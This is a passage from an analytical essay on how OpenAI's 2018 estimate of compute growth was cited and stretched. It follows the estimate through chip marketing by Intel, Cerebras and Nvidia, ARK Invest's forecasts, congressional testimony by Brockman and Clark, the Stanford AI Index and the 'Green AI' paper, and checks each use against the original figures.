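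The analysis may have mattered more as support for OpenAI's strategy than as its source. Sutskever could tell Musk in a private email that experiments were getting much larger, but to persuade investors, new employees and officials, OpenAI needed evidence they could check. A chart of 15 well-known systems was more convincing than a co-founder's impression. For example, the OpenAI LP announcement links to the analysis just before saying that OpenAI will need billions of dollars, though the link doesn't show that any investor read the analysis or was persuaded by it.

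The figure could also have strengthened a belief that OpenAI's leaders already held. Brockman gave the doubling as a reason for raising capital, which is some evidence of this. A measured trend might have made the leaders more confident about repeatedly asking for larger sums, even if they never tried to follow it exactly.

OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that its strategy didn't depend on compute doubling every 3.4 months. Long after that rate had ended, OpenAI described its business as a "flywheel" in which "more compute drives more intelligent models", which lead to better products. It raised $122 billion in 2026, much of it for computing infrastructure. That was more than 12 times what Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI would cost. Brockman still saw compute as central to how the company would win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. Amodei,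 who by then ran Anthropic, was less impressed with OpenAI's approach and called its spending "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks.

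## How did chipmakers and investors use the figure?

In his 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez suggested that the head of Nvidia or another chipmaker could show investors the compute graph and tell them, "There's demand for this thing I'm trying to build." Intel and the start-up Cerebras had already used the figures in 2019 to promote new chips, and the investment firm ARK Invest had used them in May 2020 to argue that AI was still at an early stage.

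Hernandez had in mind the simple argument that customers wanted more chips, but Intel and Cerebras had to make the harder argument that customers wanted a different kind of chip. In the same interview, Hernandez explained why such chips had rarely succeeded. A specialised chip might be two to four times better than a general-purpose one, but it was expensive to develop, and general-purpose chips caught up within two to four years. GPUs were an exception, largely because of video games. Anyone proposing a new AI chip therefore had to explain why it wouldn't soon be obsolete.

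### Intel's new training chip

Intel cited the figure when presenting its Nervana NNP-T, a processor for training neural networks. In *Deep Learning Training At Scale*, slides dated 8 August 2019 for the chip design conference Hot Chips, Yang (2019) wrote that the compute used for the largest models and training sets "doubles every 3.5 months", with a footnote linking to OpenAI's post. This is the most faithful of the commercial citations because Yang named the right quantity, limited it to the largest models and gave the source. But he used the present tense and gave no dates, although 22 months had passed since AlphaGo Zero without a much larger known training run.

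Intel launched the chip on 12 November 2019 at a summit in San Francisco, and by then it was presenting the trend as a requirement. In a press release on its investor website, Intel (2019) stated that its customers' most advanced training needs "call for performance to double every 3.5 months". It added that this would happen only with a range of products like its own, which it expected to bring in more than $3.5 billion that year. The release gave no source for the figure, which OpenAI had already corrected to 3.4 months.

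The release comes closest to what Hernandez described six months later, but it changed the figure's meaning. OpenAI had measured how much compute researchers used, which they could double by using twice as many chips. If each chip's performance had to double every 3.5 months, it would have to rise nearly elevenfold in a year. Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI products group, was more careful at the summit. He said that existing designs could not "efficiently" keep up with demand for AI compute that doubled every 3.5 months, according to AIwire's *Intel AI Summit* (2019).

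The 2018 analysis is weak evidence that existing chips were inadequate, because researchers had achieved the whole 300,000-fold increase with GPUs and Google's TPUs. It supports Rao's narrower point about efficiency, since OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips.

However, one better chip could not have helped for long. Yang reported that the NNP-T used about twice as much of its peak speed as competing products in a common type of calculation. On the trend OpenAI described, that advantage would last one doubling, or 3.5 months. The design also allowed up to 1,024 nodes to work together. If each node was one chip, that would provide ten doublings, or nearly three years of growth, but the customer would have to buy all 1,024. The trend was therefore a better argument for selling large numbers of chips than for replacing GPUs with something else.

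### From compute to "complexity"

Intel also applied the growth rate to a different quantity, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which it called "model complexity". A chart in Rao's keynote slides for the summit, *AI Delivered at Intel Scale*, showed this number on its vertical axis and was labelled "Exponential growth ~10X per year". A larger network needs more compute for each example, but total compute also depends on the number of examples, which is why AlphaGo Zero used so much of it.

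Intel's own numbers contradict the label. They appear in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Shares Details on Movidius Keem Bay, Other A.I. Hardware*, which reported that complexity was doubling every 3.5 months and gave AlexNet 26 million parameters in 2012 and the newest language model 100 billion:

- 100 billion ÷ 26 million ≈ 3,800-fold growth
- 3,800-fold growth in seven years ≈ 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling about every seven months.

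Tenfold growth for seven years would have produced a model with 260 trillion parameters.

Other reporters left the summit with very different impressions. ServeTheHome (2019) wrote that Intel saw complexity rising about tenfold a year and expected this to have "a long runway", although OpenAI had explicitly declined to predict how long its trend would last. BigDATAwire's *Deep Learning Has Hit a Wall, Intel's Rao Says* (2019) focused instead on Rao's warning that networks were growing too fast for hardware to keep up. Both accounts fit Intel's sales argument that continued growth depended on customers buying new hardware.

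In the keynote, Rao also treated size as a measure of intelligence. He showed three answers to what was apparently a question about favourite food. A limited network produced nonsense about chicken soup pizza, a bigger one gave a sensible short reply, and a still larger one described a meal at a particular sushi restaurant in Beverly Hills. Larger language models later did write fluently, as the examples suggested, but the examples did not measure how much a model would improve with ten times as many parameters or ten times as much compute.

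Nvidia, the company Hernandez named, also used the word "complexity". Its chief technology officer, Michael Kagan, wrote in an undated statement that AI models were increasing in complexity "up to 10X each year", far faster than any single computing technology was improving. He concluded that computers needed several kinds of accelerated and parallel hardware. The rate matches OpenAI's, but Kagan gave no source and could have taken it from elsewhere.

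### Cerebras and the 300,000-fold workload

Cerebras also presented at Hot Chips in August 2019. Its processor, the Wafer Scale Engine, takes up most of a silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many separate chips. *Wafer-Scale Deep Learning*, by Lie, one of the company's founders, described deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, as "the most important computational workload of our time". It claimed that "this workload grew 300,000x" between 2012 and 2018. *Building a Wafer-Scale Deep Learning Chip*, by Fricker, another founder, repeated the sentence. Neither credited OpenAI, but the number and dates almost certainly came from its analysis.

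The claim applies OpenAI's figure for the largest training runs to all deep learning, although OpenAI had warned that compute per model "differs greatly from total bulk compute". The total also includes thousands of smaller training runs and all the computation needed to run finished models. OpenAI had not measured this total, which may have grown by more or less than 300,000-fold.

This total matters far more to a chipmaker than the record does. In 2018 OpenAI believed the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million. That is under 0.3 per cent of the AI revenue Intel expected in 2019, so even ten such purchases would have made little difference to Intel. A few could have sustained a start-up, but it would have had to win those customers from Nvidia and Google.

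Hernandez gave Koehler and colleagues a much better example of demand. He recalled that Google worked out in about 2013 or 2014 that it would have to double its data centres if roughly 20 per cent of searches were by voice. The extra capacity would be for running the speech model, not training it. Hernandez added that companies facing such bills would also be willing to spend a lot on training. A record training run can therefore be a sign of much larger purchases to come, but the graph doesn't show how large.

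When it launched the chip, Cerebras also listed OpenAI with Google, Facebook, Tencent and Baidu among the organisations that considered slow training the fundamental limitation of AI. Sutskever had made a similar complaint in his 2017 emails. Slow training was a more direct argument for a faster processor than the 300,000-fold increase, because researchers could raise total compute by adding chips but could not always finish training sooner that way.

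### ARK Invest's decade of tenfold growth

On 6 May 2020, about two weeks before Hernandez's interview appeared, ARK Invest published its own version of OpenAI's graph in *The Cost of AI Training is Improving*. ARK credited OpenAI, but described compute as doubling every two years from 1960 to 2010 and then rising tenfold every year "during the past ten years". Ten years at that rate would be a ten-billion-fold increase, but OpenAI's data covered only about five years.

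ARK used the graph to argue for investing in AI as a whole. It reported that the cost of training the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on rented computers had fallen from about $1,000 in 2017 to about $10 in 2019. ARK compared this rapid decline to the first decade of Moore's law, when the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year, and concluded that AI was at a similarly early stage. It estimated that AI had added about $1 trillion to global stock market value and could add $30 trillion by 2037.

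The compute trend does little to support that forecast over a much lower one, such as $5 trillion. Growing from $1 trillion to $30 trillion in 17 years means growing about 22 per cent a year, and ARK did not explain how tenfold annual growth in training compute would lead to that. The firm expected AI to go through "decades of slower but sustained growth", so its forecast didn't require the 2018 trend to last.

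ARK's account of costs is more misleading. It attributed the growth in compute partly to hardware costs that were falling fast enough "to keep fueling the beast". Its tenfold annual fall in training costs was for training one particular network. ARK attributed a 16-fold improvement to hardware and another 8-fold to newer software and training methods, but a method that trains the same network with fewer operations doesn't make each operation cheaper. Readers who compare that fall with a tenfold annual rise in compute could easily, and wrongly, conclude that the largest runs cost no more each year. ARK itself noted that Amazon hadn't lowered the rental price of Nvidia's V100 chip since introducing it in 2017.

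An investor would want to know whether compute itself was getting cheaper. Companies can keep using more compute indefinitely if its price falls as fast as their use grows, but not if they have to spend several times more each year, as Carey had calculated in 2018. ARK omitted OpenAI's warning that cost would eventually limit growth. The article's only cautions are the standard disclaimers that forecasts are unreliable and that nothing in it is a recommendation to buy.

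### Newer figures in the same role

Chip companies later replaced the 300,000-fold increase with other numbers. *Accelerating AI and HPC for science at wafer-scale with Cerebras Systems* (Hock, 2022), presented at a training programme for supercomputer users in August 2022, showed language models needing "1800x more compute" in two years. *NVIDIA Blackwell architecture for AI factory* (Wright, 2024) included a chart on which training compute rose 8-fold every two years before the Transformer and 256-fold every two years afterwards. The slides promoted Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

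Applied Materials, which makes the machines that chip factories use, presented a similar argument to investors in July 2024. Its *SEMICON West 2024 Technology Breakfast* (2024) put the increase in training compute at 10,000-fold in five years. That September, *Cerebras* (Yung, 2024), a report for the venture capital firm Contrary, gave average growth of 4.1-fold a year. The table converts these figures to doubling times and adds Epoch AI's current estimate for comparison.

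| Source | Growth in training compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hock, Cerebras | 1,800-fold in two years | 2.2 months |
| Wright, Nvidia | 256-fold in two years | 3 months |
| Applied Materials | 10,000-fold in five years | 4.5 months |
| Yung, Contrary | 4.1-fold a year | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold a year | 5.2 months |

Cerebras and Nvidia showed even faster growth than OpenAI had, in years when the record for training compute barely rose or rose much more slowly. The difference comes mainly from the starting point. Hock's chart starts with BERT, a modest Google language model from 2018, and probably ends with GPT-3 in 2020, judging by the chart's date. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so an 1,800-fold increase would mean that BERT used only about 2. AlphaGo Zero had used about 900 times that amount the year before BERT.

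Nvidia's chart shows slow growth until 2017 and very fast growth afterwards, almost the reverse of OpenAI's history. The choice of starting model can produce this difference. From the original Transformer in June 2017 to GPT-4 in March 2023, compute rose about 2.7-million-fold and doubled every 3.2 months, close to Nvidia's rate. From AlphaGo Zero, which came only four months after the Transformer, to GPT-4, it rose about 130-fold and doubled every 9.2 months. Both calculations are correct, but the first follows one family of models from a small beginning, while the second follows the most compute anyone was known to have used. A company that took the first for growth in total demand would badly misjudge how many chips to manufacture.

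Applied Materials also said that the number of chips had grown 100-fold over the same five years, which is about 2.5-fold a year, compared with more than sixfold a year for compute. The chip count is much closer to the company's own business, because a maker of chip-making equipment earns money from the chips that factories produce, and faster chips allow compute to grow without as many extra ones.

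Yung's figures are inconsistent. He wrote that the number of parameters in new language models rose 1,000-fold from 2018 to 2020, resulting in average growth in training compute of 4.1-fold a year. But 4.1-fold annual growth comes to only 17-fold in two years, and a network with 1,000 times as many parameters would normally need at least 1,000 times as much compute unless it trained on far less data. The growth rate is close to Epoch AI's, so Yung probably combined a long-run average with an example from a period of unusually fast growth.

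OpenAI's graph was a convenient illustration for a sales argument that chip companies were already making and could make without any such figure. In August 2019, the same month as the Hot Chips talks, Applied Materials' *The AI Paradox* described AI as a $10 trillion opportunity. Gary Dickerson, the company's chief executive, cited the growth of data, rising energy use and the slowing of Moore's law as reasons to adopt new ways of making chips.

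### Decisions that came before the figure

Intel and Cerebras had almost certainly decided to build their chips before OpenAI published the trend. Yang's slides include tests dated 10 July 2019 on working NNP-T chips, less than 14 months after the analysis appeared. That is little time to design, manufacture and test a processor with 27 billion transistors. Cerebras was far enough along by July 2017 for Sutskever to want exclusive access to its hardware. Its founders date their decision to 2015, when they "saw AI on the horizon" and concluded that it would need vast amounts of compute.

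The figure could still have helped these companies raise money, find customers or win approval for the next design. The slides and press releases can't show whether it did, because they record only what sellers thought would be persuasive. To show that the figure changed a decision, one would need evidence from the people who made it, such as a buyer's explanation of an order or an investment memo that used the trend to estimate future sales. ARK's article is closer to this because it comes from an investor, but it doesn't connect the graph to any particular share purchase. It is similarly hard to show that the figure influenced Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

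Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 11 May 2026, offered 30 million shares at $150 to $160 each, to raise $4.5 billion to $4.8 billion. In its opening letter, the founders wrote that when they delivered their first systems in 2020, "the market wasn't ready" and GPUs "were not yet the bottleneck". In 2019, though, Lie had told the chip conference that scaling up with GPUs and other existing technology was "limited and costly". The founders had an interest in blaming their early difficulties on bad timing, but their sales were indeed small, with revenue of only $24.6 million in 2022, four years after OpenAI published its graph.

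By 2026 the company had changed its argument to focus on inference, where demand depends on how many people use AI, how often they use it and how much compute each use takes. Neither the founders' letter nor the filing's explanation of what drives demand mentions the 300,000-fold increase. The filing cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the market for training hardware and the part of the inference market open to Cerebras would together grow from $251 billion in 2025 to $672 billion in 2029. That is 28 per cent a year, with inference growing more than twice as fast as training.

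Cerebras's revenue reached $510 million in 2025, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement worth more than $20 billion for OpenAI to use its chips to run models quickly. Prospective shareholders could learn much more about demand for its chips from that contract than from OpenAI's graph of training runs.

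## How did legislators and government reports use the figure?

OpenAI's Brockman cited the figure at a US House hearing in June 2018, six weeks after the company published the analysis. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, cited it at another House hearing exactly a year later. Both used it mainly to argue that governments should measure AI progress themselves. In late 2019 the figure also appeared in the AI Index, an annual Stanford University report that OpenAI was helping to develop.

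### Brockman's case for taking AGI seriously

Two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held the hearing jointly on 26 June 2018, according to the official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The committee wanted to understand the difference between AGI and narrow AI, which performs one kind of task. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the session, said in her opening statement that AGI was decades away. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and studies for Congress, then testified that AGI was unlikely to arrive fully "for decades if at all".

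Brockman, the next witness, thought it might come sooner than people commonly expected. His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, started from the three things AI systems depend on: algorithms, data and compute. He argued that data was becoming less of a constraint because newer systems could learn from unlabelled text or generate their own examples in simulations, where only the number of computers limited the supply. Compute was also becoming less of a constraint, because the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. He did not know whether near-term improvements in algorithms would be enough, and concluded that it was unwise to be too confident in either direction.

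The conclusion that AGI can't be ruled out is modest and doesn't depend much on the exact doubling time. If compute doubles every 3.5 months, it grows about 145,000-fold in five years. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has since measured for frontier language models, it grows about 3,000-fold. Under the 18-month version of Moore's law that Brockman used, it grows tenfold. If a 145,000-fold increase is a reason not to rule out AGI, a 3,000-fold increase is too, though a weaker one.

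Garfinkel later identified a different weakness in the argument. Brockman didn't estimate how much compute AGI would need, so his listeners couldn't tell whether either increase would come close. To indicate scale, he said only that neural networks usually had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has biological ones, and he warned that the two numbers were not directly comparable.

### A more confident forecast

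Brockman was also more confident than Amodei and Hernandez that the trend would continue, especially when he spoke.

| Statement | Outlook for growth in compute |
|---|---|
| "AI and Compute", May 2018 | It would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue in the short term |
| Brockman's written testimony, June 2018 | OpenAI expected the trend to continue, and current technology allowed substantial increases each year for at least five years |
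| Brockman's spoken testimony, June 2018 | OpenAI expected the 3.5-month doubling to continue for the next five years |
| Clark's written testimony, June 2019 | Larger economic or research forces could alter the long-term trend |

Of the two statements about five years, the spoken one is far stronger because it specifies the rate. Brockman said that if a phone battery that lasts a day improved as much as AI compute had since 2012, it would last 800 years, and after another five years it would last 100 million. His arithmetic is right, since 300,000 days is about 820 years and a further 145,000-fold increase makes that nearly 120 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, near the end of the five years, used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would make the battery last roughly 100,000 years instead of 100 million.

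Brockman also left out the original post's caveats about economic incentives and cost. He attributed the growth partly to faster computers and partly to better ways of training on many computers at once, but did not mention the cost of the extra machines. No member of the subcommittees asked what five more years of growth would cost. Carey's calculation that companies would run out of money within that time appeared two weeks after the hearing.

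As evidence for his forecast, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups, most of them American, that were building new computers for AI. Most used proven technology, so they did not depend on a breakthrough in quantum or optical computing. He expected AI breakthroughs to continue at the same rate or faster as these machines reached the market.

A count of start-ups is weak evidence for this. It shows that investors expected demand for AI chips, but not how many of the chips would work or how much faster they would be. Faster chips alone also could not have sustained the trend for long, since most of the growth had come from using more chips.

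Randy Weber, who chaired the energy subcommittee, asked Brockman how people could train for new jobs if AI was moving so fast. Brockman replied that he didn't think "we have much ability to change the timeline". He said that many organisations influenced the technology, and that OpenAI looked at the trends to see what would become possible and when. The trend consisted of decisions by laboratories to train larger models, though no single laboratory controlled the pace. OpenAI's leaders had discussed raising their own hardware spending exponentially the year before.

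### Lipinski's question about the GAO

Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on the research subcommittee, noticed that Brockman and the GAO disagreed about AGI. He asked why, and whether Brockman thought the GAO had missed something.

Brockman said he didn't know the GAO's report well enough to comment on it directly. He thought people had mostly argued about AGI from emotion or intuition, and that it was better to look at the barriers to progress and measure how fast they were falling. He repeated that compute had grown 300,000-fold, while Moore's law would have produced a 12-fold increase, and spoke of growth of about ten orders of magnitude. The last figure seems to combine past growth with his forecast, since 300,000 multiplied by 145,000 is about 4 × 10^10. He added that this didn't mean AGI would arrive soon, but that nobody could rule it out and "we're in a fog" while hardware kept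 growing like this.

Persons agreed that computing power was growing exponentially, but said many experts were mildly sceptical that general AI would come quickly, because human intelligence was very hard to imitate and nobody had properly defined or understood it. Lipinski was short of time and moved on to the topic of jobs.

The GAO had not directly examined the question Lipinski wanted the two witnesses to settle. Persons later explained, in a written answer printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the GAO's assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI". The assessment drew on a forum of experts held in 2017, before OpenAI published its analysis. According to Brockman's written testimony, OpenAI had taken part in the GAO's study, so the GAO had a chance to hear its views.

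The compute figure could not have resolved the disagreement anyway, because Persons's doubts were about how difficult the problem was, and a count of operations is little help in judging that. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and the third witness, cautioned in her own written answers against making AGI the focus, because experts did not agree that the distinction between AI and AGI was necessary or even made sense.

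### What the members did with it

Two members responded directly to the figure. Elizabeth Esty said the advances Brockman had described made Moore's law "look puny in comparison", and that she wanted to take the conversation in that direction. She then asked about diversity among AI developers and whether the field needed centres for ethics, as medicine had. The figure seems to have made these questions feel urgent to her, though neither depended on how fast compute was growing.

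Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, had used neural networks to classify particle collisions in the 1990s and had recently worked through part of a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's software for building them. He said the algorithms had not changed much, but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He called the growth in compute a "key observation" and concluded that there would be a huge leap forward even without brilliant new ideas for algorithms. This was a stronger claim than that of Brockman, who had said that near-term improvements in algorithms would have to accompany the extra compute and that both together might not be enough.

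Foster's remarks are the clearest sign at the hearing that the figure persuaded a legislator, but he already held much of this view from his own experience. He then argued for restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on technical questions until it lost its funding in the 1990s. He had been working on this before he heard Brockman. He said the GAO's forum was already a year old, a long time in AI, and he wanted Congress to have more current advice. The speed of the trend supports this argument reasonably well, although any fast-moving field would support it too.

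The figure cannot have influenced the legislation that members mentioned that morning, because they had prepared it before Brockman spoke. Comstock was about to introduce the bill, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support AI development, and the committee planned to consider it the next day. Three members later sent Brockman written questions about AGI research, malicious use, bias and science education, but none asked about compute. Foster had said he would ask, for the record, about the best sources of information on how quickly AI would arrive. But his printed questions to Persons and to Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist who had been too ill to attend, are about patents.

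### Measurement and international coordination

The first of Brockman's two recommendations was that governments should put more resources into measuring AI, including where the field stood, how quickly it was speeding up and what might slow it down. When Comstock asked how universities and industry could work with government, he cited the study that found the 300,000-fold increase and said, "We need more of that." Other experts had tried to calm fears of AGI by calling it unimaginably distant, and Brockman advised against both panic and a lack of caution.

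The second recommendation was to lay foundations for international coordination, because the effects of AGI would cross borders. Brockman suggested starting with measurement here as well. Each government that tracked AI would build a team of specialists, who would want to compare methods with other countries and agree on common standards. He warned that AGI was less likely to turn out well if countries developed it in an adversarial climate, such as a military arms race.

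The 2018 analysis showed how useful measurement could be. OpenAI had produced it largely from published papers, at little cost compared with the systems it described, and its finding surprised people in the field. A government could easily have done the same. When Jerry McNerney asked Brockman whether he had a model for measuring progress, Brockman instead suggested standard environments in which companies and universities could test robots, and competitions to solve problems that government agencies faced. The Pentagon's technology unit, DIUx, had already held one such competition using satellite images. Brockman thought existing agencies such as NIST could do this work. These projects would show what AI systems could do, whereas the 2018 analysis showed only how much computation had gone into them.

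Brockman also recommended measurement when asked about employment. He said nobody yet had enough information to know which jobs AI would affect or when, and "that's where measurement really starts to come in". Congress could not have learned much about that from the growth rate of the largest training runs. Persons made a more relevant proposal, which was to ask the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect better data on jobs.

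Members argued for competing with China without using the figure. Lamar Smith, the chair of the full committee, compared a reported Chinese plan to invest $7 billion in AI by 2030 with the $600 million the Defense Department spent on unclassified AI work in 2016. Weber said the country could not afford to fall behind. Both spoke before Brockman, who did not use the trend to argue that America needed more chips. When Debbie Lesko asked him how the United States ranked, he said it was possibly first and that staying there was "really about the talent". OpenAI's private thinking had been different in 2017, when Sutskever wanted an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

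### Clark's testimony a year later

Clark testified to the full committee on 26 June 2019, at a hearing on the social and ethical effects of AI. The other witnesses included Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who had found that commercial face-recognition systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women. In their opening statements, the witnesses mostly discussed systems already in use, which few people would have expected to be among the largest training runs.

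In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) gave the 300,000-fold increase but no doubling time. He described it as growth over the past six years, although the latest record-setting training run in the data, AlphaGo Zero's, was by then 20 months old. He also wrote that OpenAI had analysed the "total amount" of computing that went into the systems in recent research papers. A reader could take this to mean all AI research combined, which OpenAI had not measured. His spoken testimony, in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), more accurately limited the increase to "certain AI systems".

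In June 2019, Clark still used the original 18-month doubling and 12-fold increase in his comparison with Moore's law. As OpenAI's policy director, he would probably have known if OpenAI had already changed the doubling period to two years, so that correction most likely came later, unless he was copying from Brockman's testimony.

Clark was more careful than Brockman about the outlook for growth. He told the committee that the increase implied significant spending, mainly by industry, and that economic forces could therefore alter the trend. Brockman had left out this link to spending. Clark's view fit the evidence better, because the compute used in the largest known run had barely increased since Brockman testified.

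Clark concluded from the figure that AI might progress faster than people intuitively expected, because people are bad at imagining a 300,000-fold increase. He also concluded that the weaknesses of AI systems could grow as the systems used more compute, so a failure that did little harm in a small system might do much more in a large one.

The second conclusion connected the figure to the subject of the hearing, but the figure alone does not support it. A larger system can have fewer faults as well as more serious ones. Clark noted that the best image-recognition systems had improved from about 72 per cent accuracy in 2010 to more than 97 per cent in 2017, while compute rose enormously. He also considered developers' mistakes, such as choosing unrepresentative data, more common and more harmful at the time than failures of the learning algorithm, and more compute neither causes nor fixes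 a poor choice of data. His point is stronger if it means that companies would give larger systems more important work, but that depends on how people use the systems.

He asked the government to do four main things:

- test systems on the market for harmful failures such as bias, possibly through NIST
- disclose more about the AI that federal agencies buy and use
- fund more academic research, with new money
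- build up its own ability to measure and forecast AI, like a public weather service.

Only the last of these drew much support from the compute figure. Face-recognition software that misidentifies people needs testing however fast compute grows. The comparison with weather forecasting does rely on rapid change, since there would be little reason to forecast a field that wasn't changing, but fivefold annual growth would justify forecasting just as well as elevenfold growth. Clark thought the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a bill already before Congress, could help with both funding and measurement because it would give NIST more money.

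In a footnote to his testimony, Clark described how hard it was to measure AI use. He served on the steering committee of the AI Index, which had spent more than two years trying to find out where companies and agencies were using AI. The data were "piecemeal and partial", and often came from vendors' press releases, the media or leaks. Training compute was unusual because researchers routinely published enough detail for OpenAI to estimate it. The committee hearing Clark's testimony therefore had a precise number for something only loosely related to the harms it was investigating, and very little data on how widely the systems causing those harms were used.

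Whittaker told the same hearing that much public knowledge of AI came from the marketing departments of a few companies. The compute analysis was also a company's account of its own field, but OpenAI had published its method and most of its calculations, so outsiders could check them. Clark said he could speak bluntly because OpenAI did not sell products that regulation might affect. That was true at the time, but OpenAI had already set up its for-profit company, and Microsoft announced its investment four weeks after the hearing.

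Clark testified at a favourable time. Jim Baird, speaking for the committee's Republicans, said members would work on legislation for a national AI strategy over the next few months. But Baird and the chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, had both mentioned advances in computing power before Clark spoke, so they already knew the general idea. President Trump had also issued an executive order on AI earlier that year. Clark may have strengthened the case for measurement, but the administration and Congress had reasons to act on AI that did not come from OpenAI's chart.

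### The Stanford AI Index

The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* reproduced OpenAI's analysis in its chapter on technical performance. It credited OpenAI, explained the methods and used the corrected numbers. The AI Index took its data from OpenAI, and Clark helped to run the AI Index, so the report did not independently confirm the analysis.

In its highlights, the AI Index shortened the finding to "Post-2012, compute has been doubling every 3.4 months." This leaves out OpenAI's name and the fact that the figure applied only to the largest training runs. The wording also implies that compute was still doubling at that rate about two years after AlphaGo Zero. Someone who read only the highlights could reasonably have concluded that all computing for AI was growing more than elevenfold a year.

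The AI Index reported the trend but based no recommendation on it. It listed some open questions about measurement and suggested that the field needed ways to measure how efficiently AI systems used compute and data, as well as how capable they were. Hernandez and Brown published an efficiency measure for image recognition the following year.

The same chapter also reported a fall in training costs, which seems to point the other way. In October 2017, training a network to classify images with at least 93 per cent accuracy cost $2,323 on rented computers. Less than a year later it cost just over $12, a fall of more than 99 per cent. Like the figures ARK published later, these are for one fixed task rather than the largest training runs, but the AI Index did not explain the difference. Within a few pages, an official could have found support for the view that training AI was becoming more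 affordable and for the view that it was becoming less so.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2019 AI Report Tracks Profound Growth*, a summary of the AI Index, quoted the shortened finding as evidence that "AI computational power" was accelerating faster than traditional processor development. This turned a statement about how much compute researchers used into one about how quickly hardware was improving. An official who believed it might have expected the price of AI computing to fall sharply, when the largest training runs were becoming more expensive.

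The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on economic policy, also put the AI Index highlights and the technical chapter on its AI website, in copies dating from July 2020. This made the figure easy for officials to find, but hosting the material does not mean the OECD endorsed its numbers or used them to support a policy.

### From operations to chips, money and power

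Governments could argue for spending on AI without citing a growth rate. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an official advisory body, included a chapter called "Accelerating AI Innovation" in its 2021 final report and opened the chapter's summary with the need to remain the world's leader. The commission called for substantial new investment in research and for national infrastructure that would give more people access to the resources behind AI. Smith and Weber had made much the same argument about leadership in 2018.

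By 2022, Lohn and Musser at CSET, where Clark had been a research fellow, were using the trend to argue that growth in compute would have to slow. They advised governments to concentrate on researchers. This advice depended on the figure much more than Brockman's or Clark's recommendations had, because they assumed that compute could not keep driving progress as it had.

More recent work for policymakers uses lower estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper by researchers at Georgetown, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute grows about 1,200-fold in five years, less than a hundredth of the growth Brockman forecast to Congress.

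The paper also expresses growth in quantities that governments have to plan for. If the trends it identifies continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. A legislator could use those numbers to judge whether the electricity grid was adequate or whether a public project could compete. That would have been very difficult with a 300,000-fold increase in operations. In 2018, Carey had treated the same amount, $200 billion, as the upper limit for a single training run, although a supercomputer can train many models over several years.

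## How did the figure feed arguments about energy use and access to computing?

Critics of the growth in compute also used OpenAI's figure. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the graph and argued that researchers should try to get results with less compute. Others, including OpenAI, used the figure to argue that universities needed more compute. Both arguments started from the worry that AI research was becoming too expensive for anyone outside a few rich organisations.

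### Green AI

Schwartz and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, used "Red AI" for research that gets better results by using enormous amounts of compute, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without increasing compute. They objected to the trend because training had a large carbon footprint and its price made it hard for academics and students to take part, particularly those from emerging economies. They wanted "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

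"Green AI" blamed the growth in computing on the habit of judging systems by accuracy alone. In a small sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75 and 90 per cent of the papers at each conference aimed mainly at better accuracy. Only 10 per cent of the papers at the language conference and 20 per cent at the computer vision conference claimed to improve efficiency.

Schwartz and colleagues summarised the cost of a result, R, in a formula:

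Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of experiments with different settings. Doubling any of them doubles the total computation. OpenAI's figure covers E and D but usually leaves out H, because it counts only the training run that produced the final model. H can be very large. Schwartz and colleagues cite a case in which DeepMind researchers tried 1,500 combinations of settings for a language model. OpenAI's totals therefore understate the computation used to produce a result, though not necessarily how fast that computation grew.

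Schwartz and colleagues mainly proposed that papers report the number of operations behind a result, including the experiments used to tune it. They considered other measures, but carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware, so none of these allows a fair comparison between laboratories. The number of parameters doesn't depend on hardware, but two models of the same size can do very different amounts of work. They also asked reviewers to give credit for efficiency and encouraged researchers to show how accuracy rose with the amount of computation. They called Green AI an option rather than a mandate, and accepted that Red AI had produced valuable work.

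"Green AI" described the 300,000-fold rise as growth in the computation "required for deep learning research", but the figure applies only to the largest training runs. The low-compute results in OpenAI's appendix suggest that the kind of research it called for was still possible. The paper's evidence of diminishing returns supports its case better. Between two successive image-recognition networks, ResNet and ResNeXt, the operations needed per image rose by almost 35 per cent and accuracy by only 0.5 per cent.

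More efficient methods also don't guarantee that total compute use will fall. Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same period in which compute rose 300,000-fold. Researchers evidently used the compute they saved, and far more, on larger models. Rewarding efficiency is therefore more likely to help an undergraduate with a laptop than to reduce emissions.

### From operations to energy

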